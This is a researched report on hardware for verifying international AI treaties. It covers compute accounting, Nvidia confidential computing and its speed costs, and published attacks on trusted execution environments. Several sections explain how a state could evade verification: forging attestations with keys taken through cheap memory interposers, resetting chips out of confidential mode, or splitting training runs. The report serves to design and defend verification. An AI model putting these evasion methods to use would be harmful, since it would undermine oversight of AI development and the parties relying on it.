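# Hardware for verifying AI treaties: maturity, cost and development roadmap

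## What the hardware must prove, and how readiness and cost are measured

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would monitor accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known. A state that had promised to limit its AI development would let others check how it used those chips. Inspectors could do some of the checking in person. Other checks could use functions inside the accelerator or devices attached to it, which researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms.

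No treaty yet calls for such checks, though pressure for one grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for international work on tools to slow AI development deliberately (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). According to the petition, the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later, he urged the Security Council to seek common methods of evaluating and verifying those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,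 have already drafted a detailed agreement under which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties would not trust each other.

### Why a treaty would look to chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives physical and commercial reasons to base verification on chips. Frontier training needs an enormous amount of computation ("compute"), which has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of accelerators need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Compute can be counted, and sellers can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Few firms make the hardware, and TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and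 Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits.

None of this is permanent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists developments that could erode it: better algorithms reach a given capability with less compute, China is investing in its own chip industry, and startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

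Most hardware checks also cannot find a secret data center, because they monitor chips that the other side already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world holds 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Accounting for these chips would require declarations, supply-chain records and intelligence work.

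For chips inside a monitored facility, a crude alternative to verification hardware is to cut the power and check that it stays off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. Better verification would let permitted work continue, which makes an agreement easier to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The hardware is therefore worth developing only if it is less intrusive than inspections and less disruptive than a shutdown.

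### Three claims a treaty might need checked

Researchers call the party whose compliance is in question the prover and the party checking it the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows these terms from computer security. The prover might be a government or a company under its jurisdiction, and the verifier another government or an international body. The prover wants to keep its models and data secret. The verifier may want to keep its tests secret because, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*, a prover that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them while defying their purpose.

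A verifier cannot measure a promise to "slow down". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. Three examples cover much of the range of such claims.

The location claim is that the chips are where the prover declared them to be. To support it, the hardware must establish which chip is answering and roughly where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method, where inspectors count chips and install cameras, and a remote method, where servers around the world time a chip's replies. The remote method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can impersonate the chip from another place. Checking a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

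The inference-only claim is that a cluster runs inference and does no training. Inference means using a finished model to answer requests; training means adjusting the model itself. A treaty that froze new models but let existing services continue would need this claim. Amodo, a hardware firm building a verification pilot, includes it among the examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Because the claim is negative, the verifier has to rule out undeclared work. It helps that chips training a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the large sets of numerical corrections that training produces, while a chatbot's answers are small amounts of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an outside connection that can carry text but is too slow for gradients. Ansari warns that training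 and inference may come to look more alike as architectures change, which would weaken any test that relies on the differences between them.

The training claim is that a run followed the declared code and stayed under a compute limit. Such limits usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that existing rules rely on developers' own figures. To check those figures, a verifier needs to know which program ran, on what data, for how many operations, and whether the prover continued the run somewhere else. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been recorded as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each.

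A meter on one run would miss that trick. The remedy is compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up everything the known chips could have done and subtracts everything it has confirmed as permitted. If C is the total capacity over a period, V the verified part and L the smallest forbidden run, the prover is in the clear only when

C − V < L.

A verifier can account for most of the computation and still miss a large training run. If each accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 of them perform about 10^25 operations in a month. A verifier that accounts for 95% of that work leaves about 5 × 10^23 operations unexplained, nearly enough to train another BLOOM. With 100,000 accelerators, the same 5% would hide a run of 10^25 operations in two months. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to activities that use thousands of high-end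 chips for months because methods that sample and approximate may be unable to tell small violations from noise.

### Roots of trust, attestation and protected execution

Several mechanisms share a few components from commercial computer security. The chipmaker fuses a secret key into the chip during manufacture. The small part of the chip that holds this key is called the root of trust, because the chip's other security checks depend on it. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the maker's digital signature on the firmware, the chip's lowest-level software, before running it. The chip can then produce an attestation, which is a statement of its identity and of the software it has loaded, signed with a key that traces back to the root of trust. The verifier checks the signature and compares the software's digital fingerprint with the one it expects.

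A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the processor, meant to keep code and data safe from the operating system, other software and even the machine's owner. Confidential computing is the commercial use of TEEs to protect data during processing. It suits verification because two parties can approve a program, run it on private data and see only the result. Harack describes a similar demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on data that each kept private.

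An attestation identifies a chip and its software, but it does not by itself count operations or cover chips that were never connected. It is only as trustworthy as the key and the firm that installed it. A Chinese verifier would have reason to doubt a signature that depends on an American company's honesty, and an American verifier would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software for hidden backdoors.

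### Readiness levels, and the adversary they leave out

Engineers describe maturity with technology readiness levels (TRLs). NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels, and a 1995 white paper extended it to nine, according to the National Academies. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines level 1 as a basic principle that has been observed and reported, and level 2 as an idea for applying it. Level 3 requires a proof of concept. At level 4 a rough version of the component works in the laboratory, and at level 5 a better one works in simulated operating conditions. Level 6 requires a high-fidelity prototype in a relevant environment, level 7 a prototype in the actual operating environment, and level 8 the final product, with its tests complete. A technology reaches level 9 when it has worked successfully in a real mission.

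The definition of each readiness level from 5 upwards refers to an environment. *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), defines level 9 as successful operation in the "intended environment". For a spacecraft part, that means vacuum, cold and radiation. For a verification device, it also includes people who study the design, want to defeat it and can change tactics if the device works.

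The readiness of confidential computing depends on who might attack it. Its usual customer is a company that rents cloud computers and wants to keep its data from other tenants and the cloud provider. Under a treaty, the prover might be a state that owns the machine, controls the building and can take the chip to a laboratory. A feature used for years in the cloud could deserve a readiness score of 9 there and a far lower one under a treaty. Harack writes that the industry built confidential computing for commercial purposes, not to withstand great powers, though it is probably good enough to begin verifying commercial models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also thinks its confidentiality is unlikely to hold against every state's capabilities.

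Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Commercial actors would mostly attack through software: altering firmware, disguising workloads, or exploiting errors in the logic that checks licences. Well-resourced non-state groups could also measure a chip's power use to infer its secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. A state can open the chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

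State attacks of that last sort are slow, and Ansari argues that even a capable state would lack the resources to repeat them on thousands of chips. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture that reaches a whole production run, and therefore favours tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find later. The argument about scale seems right for a secret that differs from chip to chip. But where many chips share a key or a design flaw, one successful attack might work on all of them.

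Opponents differ in aims as well as skills. Jacob Feldgoise of the research center CSET, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), judged ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed replies, secure enough for enforcing US export controls. The opponents there are smugglers, and a method is good enough if it produces leads and makes smuggling more expensive. A treaty partner deciding whether to hold back its own AI program would want much stronger evidence.

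### Four kinds of cost

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could use to verify each other's compliance range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, to "total impossibility". The estimates may differ partly because experts make different assumptions about the adversary, and partly because "cost" can mean at least four things.

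Development costs cover design, prototypes and attempts to break them. These costs can be low for software. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years to set up and maintain a location-checking network with several dozen servers. Developing a chip that can resist tampering by its owner would cost more.

Verification circuits take up chip area that designers could otherwise use for arithmetic. One published off-switch design spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use fewer than 400 million transistors, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari finds the transistor allowance tight once designers add protection against power measurement and voltage attacks.

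Verification slows computing by encrypting data, routing traffic through a checking device, or setting accelerators aside to repeat work. Unlike the cost of design, this loss continues for as long as the system runs and grows with the number of accelerators. A 5% slowdown across 100,000 accelerators is equivalent to losing 5,000 of them.

The last measure is the time until enough hardware carries the feature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would need four more years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In the meantime, a prover could move forbidden work to older chips unless the verifier monitored those in some other way. Baker and colleagues note that engineers could fit some versions of external devices to accelerators already in use, which might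 shorten the wait.

The main candidates run, roughly in this order, from features on sale to designs that nobody has built in full:

| Mechanism | What it does | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Runs code in a protected area and attests to the software loaded | Training; chip identity for all three |
| Ping-based location verification | Bounds a chip's distance from a known server by timing a signed reply | Location |
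| Network taps and recomputation | Copy a cluster's traffic and re-run a sample of declared work on separate hardware | Inference-only; training |
| Power monitoring | Infers the type of workload from electricity use | Inference-only |
| On-chip metering, licensing and networking limits | Count operations, require a valid licence, or restrict links between chips | Inference-only; training |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Seal a checking processor in with the accelerator and apply updateable rules | All three |

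## Confidential computing in Nvidia accelerators: what ships today and what it costs in speed

Nvidia has sold data-center GPUs with a trusted execution environment since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A treaty verifier would mainly want the environment's attestation feature. Many of the chips a treaty would cover already contain the necessary circuits, so this mechanism needs less new engineering than any other in the table above.

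### A confidential session, step by step

Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its software and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Nvidia's own white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describes the same process in less detail. Together they give this sequence:

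1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it. Software cannot read the key.
2. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU, since the setting takes effect only after a reset. The chip then goes through secure boot, one stage of firmware after another.
3. The GPU closes most of the channels through which the host computer normally controls it. Gu and colleagues scanned the main control window of an H100 and found that 99.78% of its fields returned zero in confidential mode. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what they all do.
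4. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. This requires an Intel processor with a feature called TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees a shared secret with the GPU. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from it for the different channels between them. Data then crosses in encrypted form through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both can reach.
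5. The GPU produces an attestation report with 64 records, which hold digital fingerprints of components such as firmware and configuration settings. It signs the report with a key derived from the factory secret.
6. A verifier program follows the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's reference fingerprints and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

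The customer can run the verifier program inside the virtual machine or use Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the service checks the GPU's report together with evidence from the CPU. The GPU's report covers firmware and the driver, while the CPU measures the software image that the virtual machine loaded, so anyone who wants to know which program is running has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia.

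A foreign inspectorate could run its own copy of the verifier and keep its own archive of reference fingerprints, but it would still depend on Nvidia to certify only genuine chips and sign only trustworthy firmware.

### From one GPU to a rack

The first Hopper release protected one GPU at a time. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their test server but could give only one to a confidential virtual machine. Confidential computing now supports multi-GPU work, and claims to the contrary date from that period.

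Nvidia then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs of a Hopper server to one virtual machine. It became generally available with version 12.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In this mode the GPUs still exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between them, so the protection relies on one customer having the whole server.

Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. The operator can divide a server among several customers. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two confidential virtual machines at once on a server with eight B300s, a Blackwell model, and each could see only its own two GPUs. They also found that the attestation doesn't cover the host software that programs the NVLink switches or the routes that software sets.

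Vera Rubin, the current generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack, which Nvidia's product page describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia attributed this to the confidential computing built into its own Vera CPU. With that CPU, a verifier would no longer have to trust Intel or AMD but would rely more on Nvidia. The racks are in production, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

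A rack can serve a very large model but is too small for a frontier training run. In one test of the B200, another Blackwell model, each GPU sustained about 6 × 10^14 operations a second while training. At that rate, 72 GPUs would need more than seven years to perform 10^25 operations. Rubin chips are faster, but a run of that size would still need many racks.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU and on to that server's GPU, passing through the slow encrypted channel between CPU and GPU at each end. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and network card join the protected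 area directly, but the software and hardware that Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May 2026 workshop organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, similarly describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Such a model would not fit in one confidential server with eight B200s, which have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. Rubin's 72-GPU domain should ease the memory problem for serving, but large-scale training remains the harder case.

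### What protection costs in speed

Early tests on Hopper showed that the GPU itself hardly slows down. A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues found that traffic between the CPU and GPU was an important source of delay, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The Blackwell tests of 2026 confirm this and add measurements of several GPUs working together.

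Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran each workload twice on the same server with eight B200s, first with confidential mode on and then with it off. Yin and Wang, of the confidential computing firm Phala, made similar comparisons on B300s. Nvidia published its own B300 results in July. The table shows how much confidential mode reduced throughput. For serving, the number of simultaneous requests corresponds to batch size.

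| Test | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Serving a 27-billion-parameter model, 128 requests at once, default settings | 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, 16 to 64 requests, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving a 72-billion-parameter model, 1 to 32 requests, modified software | Under 1% |
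| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, 32 requests, tuned | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Serving a 397-billion-parameter model, 4 to 256 requests, tuned | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% |

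(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.)

The large losses on single GPUs come from the link to the CPU. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but received data from the CPU at only 11 gigabytes a second, down from 55. The program also had to wait for transfers that would normally overlap with computation. When they profiled the 27-billion-parameter model, one kind of small CPU-to-GPU copy accounted for 99% of the time lost (1.545 of 1.561 seconds).

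Asad and Grunseid also traced single-GPU losses to this link, but they blame a different operation in the same serving program, vLLM. In their tests, sending each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and a typical step involved about 185 commands. Yin and Wang had ruled out sending commands as the cause of the slowdown they measured. The two teams used different models and software versions, so both explanations may be right.

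Software changes can recover much of the lost speed. Yin and Wang cut a 21% loss to 9% by changing one scheduling setting. Asad and Grunseid almost eliminated the single-GPU penalty by moving the copying to a separate software thread, among other changes.

When several GPUs work together, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. Its size depends on how much the GPUs communicate. When Asad and Grunseid served the 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of eight, the loss in speed halved to 1.5%. When they cut the answers from 2,048 tokens (word fragments) to 256, the loss rose to 14%, because processing the prompt takes much more communication than generating the answer. In training, GPUs exchange data at every step, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to that traffic. The CPU-GPU link, which caused nearly all the loss in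 Yin and Wang's profile, contributed almost nothing in training.

Nvidia advertises that confidential computing runs at "up to 98%" of unprotected speed. The average across the 14 settings in its own table was just over 96%, so the advertised figure only slightly overstates typical speed for well-tuned serving.

The training figures are less certain because they come from one team using one server, and none of the teams measured training across several servers. All three sets of results come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 numbers come from single runs. Still, the range from under 1% to 39% is too wide to be noise, and the teams broadly agree on what causes it.

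Confidential computing may slow faster chips by a larger percentage. The same serving software slowed by about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on a B300, because the B300 computes faster but its encrypted link is no faster. The Blackwell percentages may therefore be a poor guide to Rubin.

### The bill for a large cluster

Consider a company that trains models on 100,000 accelerators and pays $3 an hour for each, an assumed price. Its yearly bill is

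100,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $2.6 billion.

In Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit training test, a step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it. The protected cluster would therefore complete about 88% as many steps in a year (13.95 / 15.8). The lost 12% is worth about $310 million, and the company would need about 13,000 more accelerators to make up for it.

If the cluster served finished models with a 3% loss of speed, the cost would be about $79 million a year. With unmodified software, the loss would be 39% and the cost about $1 billion a year. A government negotiating an inference-only agreement could therefore cut the cost of compliance more by paying for software engineering than by waiting for new chips.

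The $310 million figure is probably too low for training because it applies the speed loss inside one server to 100,000 accelerators, which leaves out the slow path between servers.

The other overheads are small. Nvidia already builds the circuits into the chip. Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's memory, less than half a percent, and Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use.

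### Companies already pay for attested inference

Apple is the most prominent user of Nvidia's confidential computing. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Nvidia announced that the service now runs partly on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud. Software can check a server's attestation before any personal data is sent to it. This is the closest commercial parallel to treaty verification, because one party checks a machine that another party runs.

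Other companies use the feature to protect their models. Dell and SpaceXAI run proprietary models on customers' premises without exposing the weights. In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers do the same on cloud companies' dedicated servers, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

AI laboratories also have reasons to prove which model produced an answer. Such proof could let an auditor confirm that the model in service is the one that passed its safety tests, and could help the laboratory detect an insider who had swapped or altered it. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report describes this kind of proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, and notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights.

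Commercial demand for confidential computing should help a future treaty, because it funds better software and gives engineers practice in running attested systems at scale. It does much less to help verify training, since customers pay to protect their prompts and weights, and few have any reason to ask a developer how much computation went into a model.

### What a treaty needs beyond an attestation

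A verifier can use a valid set of reports to confirm that a genuine Nvidia GPU started in confidential mode with approved firmware, attached to a virtual machine that had loaded a particular software image. This is already useful for an inference-only agreement, because the parties could approve an image that serves models and contains no training code, then check that the virtual machines attached to the declared chips had loaded it. If the approved image were general-purpose AI software, the verifier would learn little from the reports, because the operator could use the software for almost anything.

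The performance counters in Nvidia's chips might supply the count of operations that an attestation lacks, and Ansari discusses adapting them as the cheapest way to build a compute meter. But Nvidia switches them off in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A verifier therefore cannot use the counters and full confidential mode together in the product as it ships.

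The parties could instead put a program in the approved image that records each training step and signs the total. This would need no new chips, but the count would be only as trustworthy as the protected environment around it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues for dedicated hardware instead, with a separate processor that checks the accelerator's work from inside a tamper-resistant casing. Software counting looks adequate for a company with a reputation to protect. Its reliability against a state depends on how well the protected environment withstands physical attack, and Nvidia's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the product is meant to stop.

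Undeclared work is a harder problem, because confidential mode is optional. An operator could reset the chips into ordinary mode, run a forbidden job, reset them again and present a clean report. Attestation normally happens only at startup, so the verifier would have to demand frequent signed reports and treat any period without one as unverified. The gaps between reports would have to be short, because at the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 10,000 chips left unwatched for one day could perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, 60% of the computation that trained BLOOM.

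## The security record of trusted execution environments

Frequent attestation helps only if the prover cannot forge it. Since 2018, academic researchers have repeatedly forged attestations on Intel and AMD processors, at first with software alone and later also with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. These attacks matter for accelerators because Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs rely on an Intel or AMD processor to show which program is running.

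### Intel SGX and the slow arrival of fixes

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects small sections of a program, called enclaves, from everything else on the machine. Ansari treats SGX's history as a warning. In 2018, Foreshadow let software read enclave memory, including the keys that sign attestations. Plundervolt (2019) used software to lower the processor's voltage until calculations inside enclaves went wrong. SGAxe (2020) also extracted attestation keys. These attacks needed no special equipment, and Intel responded by updating its microcode, the built-in code that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

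*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of SGX attacks, reports that computer makers typically took almost two months to release a patch after a flaw was published, based on six common flaws. Some products never got one. Intel also had to stop accepting attestations from unpatched machines, which took longer because it first gave owners time to update. Intel learned of one flaw, AepicLeak, in December 2021, and it became public in August 2022. Intel planned to start rejecting unpatched machines in March 2023, but later moved the date up to November 2022.

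Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, was exposed in the meantime. It kept the same master key in every participant's enclave. The researchers bought a vulnerable PC, joined the network with a valid attestation and extracted the key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Secret's developers stopped admitting new machines three days after the researchers confirmed the problem, but this could not restore the secrecy of earlier transactions.

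### Software attacks on protected virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run customers' virtual machines. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to break SEV-SNP's guarantee that the host cannot alter what runs inside the virtual machine.

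Researchers published at least five more attacks in 2026. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that let a host run its own code inside a protected machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* explains that Fabricked let a cloud company read protected memory and forge attestations without touching the hardware. *BreakFAST* needed only control of the hypervisor. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, also produced forged attestations. *SKYFALL* let a host read secrets but not change them.

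AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor as hostile, so these attacks broke protections that AMD claims to provide. AMD fixes flaws of this kind, but the fixes take months. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD lists first updates dated August 12, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. Both attacks became public in November, but AMD didn't plan to send server makers the full firmware for Mior until December. Server owners then have to wait for their manufacturer's version.

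### Cheap attacks on server memory

A server keeps most of its working data in removable memory modules outside the processor, and the processor encrypts the data it stores there. On personal computers, SGX also checked that nobody had altered the data or replaced it with an older copy. Intel dropped those checks on servers to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

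Someone with access to the server can exploit the gap with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of components. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and that of BadRAM from ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. All the attacks in the table also require control of the server's software.

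| Attack | Published | Equipment | What failed | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Under $10 | AMD SEV-SNP: memory protection and attestation | Firmware updates |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on DDR4: secrecy of attestation keys | Out of scope |
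| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on current DDR5: secrecy of keys | Out of scope |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | The same products on DDR5: integrity of memory; on TDX, also attestation | Coordinated disclosure |

"Out of scope" means that the vendor never promised to stop such attacks. Intel repeated that position in its notice on *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can remove the weakness, and Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors. A full fix would therefore require new processors.

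AMD sometimes uses firmware to fix physical weaknesses that fall outside its threat model. Its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one such attack, on its security processor. AMD had released fixes for its main server chips in November and December 2025, months before it published the notice.

DDRop makes the processor read old data as if it were current. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to copy a protected machine's memory and then restore the original contents, so the machine's attestation looked normal. They also gave their own virtual machine the launch record of a trusted one, and Intel's firmware then issued a valid report for it. TDX's stronger memory protection mode does not prevent this forgery.

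None of the attacks in the table extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer, so an attack on it would probably need a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues got around the GPU's protection more simply, by presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Nvidia's attestations did not identify the virtual machine that requested them, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a copy of an Ars Technica article.

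### A treaty reverses the assumption about the owner

A cloud customer can often accept the risk of these physical attacks, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with servers. Chuang and colleagues advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

A treaty verifier cannot follow that advice, because the owner of the building is the party it has to check. The prover can practise on spare machines for months and tamper with servers before they go into service. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access as one way for an attacker to reach a server, but a government that runs its own data center would already have access.

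The equipment is also too cheap to deter a state. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight per server, has 12,500 servers. One DDRop device for each server would cost about $2 million in parts, less than a thousandth of the cluster's $2.6 billion yearly cost in the earlier example. Installation would add labour, but only minutes per device.

### What a prover can do with one stolen key

Intel certifies a key unique to each machine, and that key certifies a second key, which signs the individual reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine's key from a fully updated server and used it to certify a signing key they had made themselves. They could then sign any report they liked, on any computer, without a TEE.

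Such a forged report would pass a verifier's usual checks. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to Intel, and the software's fingerprint matches because the forger has copied the approved one. A prover could train a new model on a cluster while claiming that the cluster was running approved inference software. The prover would not need to fake the GPU's report, because that report does not cover the program.

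A register of declared processors would limit the damage from stolen keys. The verifier would accept only reports signed by listed machines, so an attacker could use each stolen key to impersonate only one of them. To hide a large training run, a prover would have to compromise thousands of servers, which would take more work and leave more evidence for inspectors to find. Some blockchain projects are already introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure data center.

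The verifier must also know which machine it is connected to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. None of the seven ways of combining them that the study tested stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The protocol checks a server's software but not its location. A treaty could add location checks or have inspectors record which keys belong to which rack.

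### Guards, samples, open designs and revocation

Physical guarding is the most direct defense. The inspections and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose could start almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of their paper. Because a DDRop device takes minutes to install, monthly visits would not be enough. Inspectors would need to examine each server when it arrived, then seal it or keep it under constant watch. This is a burden, but pointing a camera at a closed rack reveals much less than letting an inspector read the code.

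Sampling would let inspectors open only a few machines. If a prover has altered a fraction *f* of its chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the prover has altered 1% of 100,000 accelerators, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of exposing the tampering. If the inspection destroys the chips, it would cost $9 million at an assumed $30,000 per chip. But if the prover has altered only ten chips, the same sample has about a 3% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread tampering but a poor way to detect the theft of a single key that many machines accept, which is another reason to keep keys separate and registered. Sampling also works only if examiners can recognise an altered chip. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose designers considered its highest level, which includes destructive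 tests, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Open designs would also make it easier for a foreign verifier to rule out mistakes or backdoors, which is hard while Nvidia keeps its design largely secret. Ansari suggests OpenTitan and Caliptra, two published designs for roots of trust, as possible building blocks. Outsiders could examine these before the design goes to the factory, but they would still have to check that the factory had made the chip as published. Openness alone would not have prevented the memory attacks, which exploit a known trade-off between security and capacity.

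Rapid key revocation can stop a known forgery, as Secret Network's quick response showed. Under a treaty, however, the verifier may never learn that a key was stolen, and revocation also affects honest machines. If a flaw forces the verifier to reject a whole model of processor, all the computation on those servers moves from verified to unverified, and a compliant prover could fail the accounting test, C − V < L, overnight. Intel was reluctant to cut off unpatched machines because of a similar conflict. A treaty would need to settle in advance how long a prover may keep running machines with the affected processors and which inspections replace the lost attestations.

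### Is tamper evidence enough?

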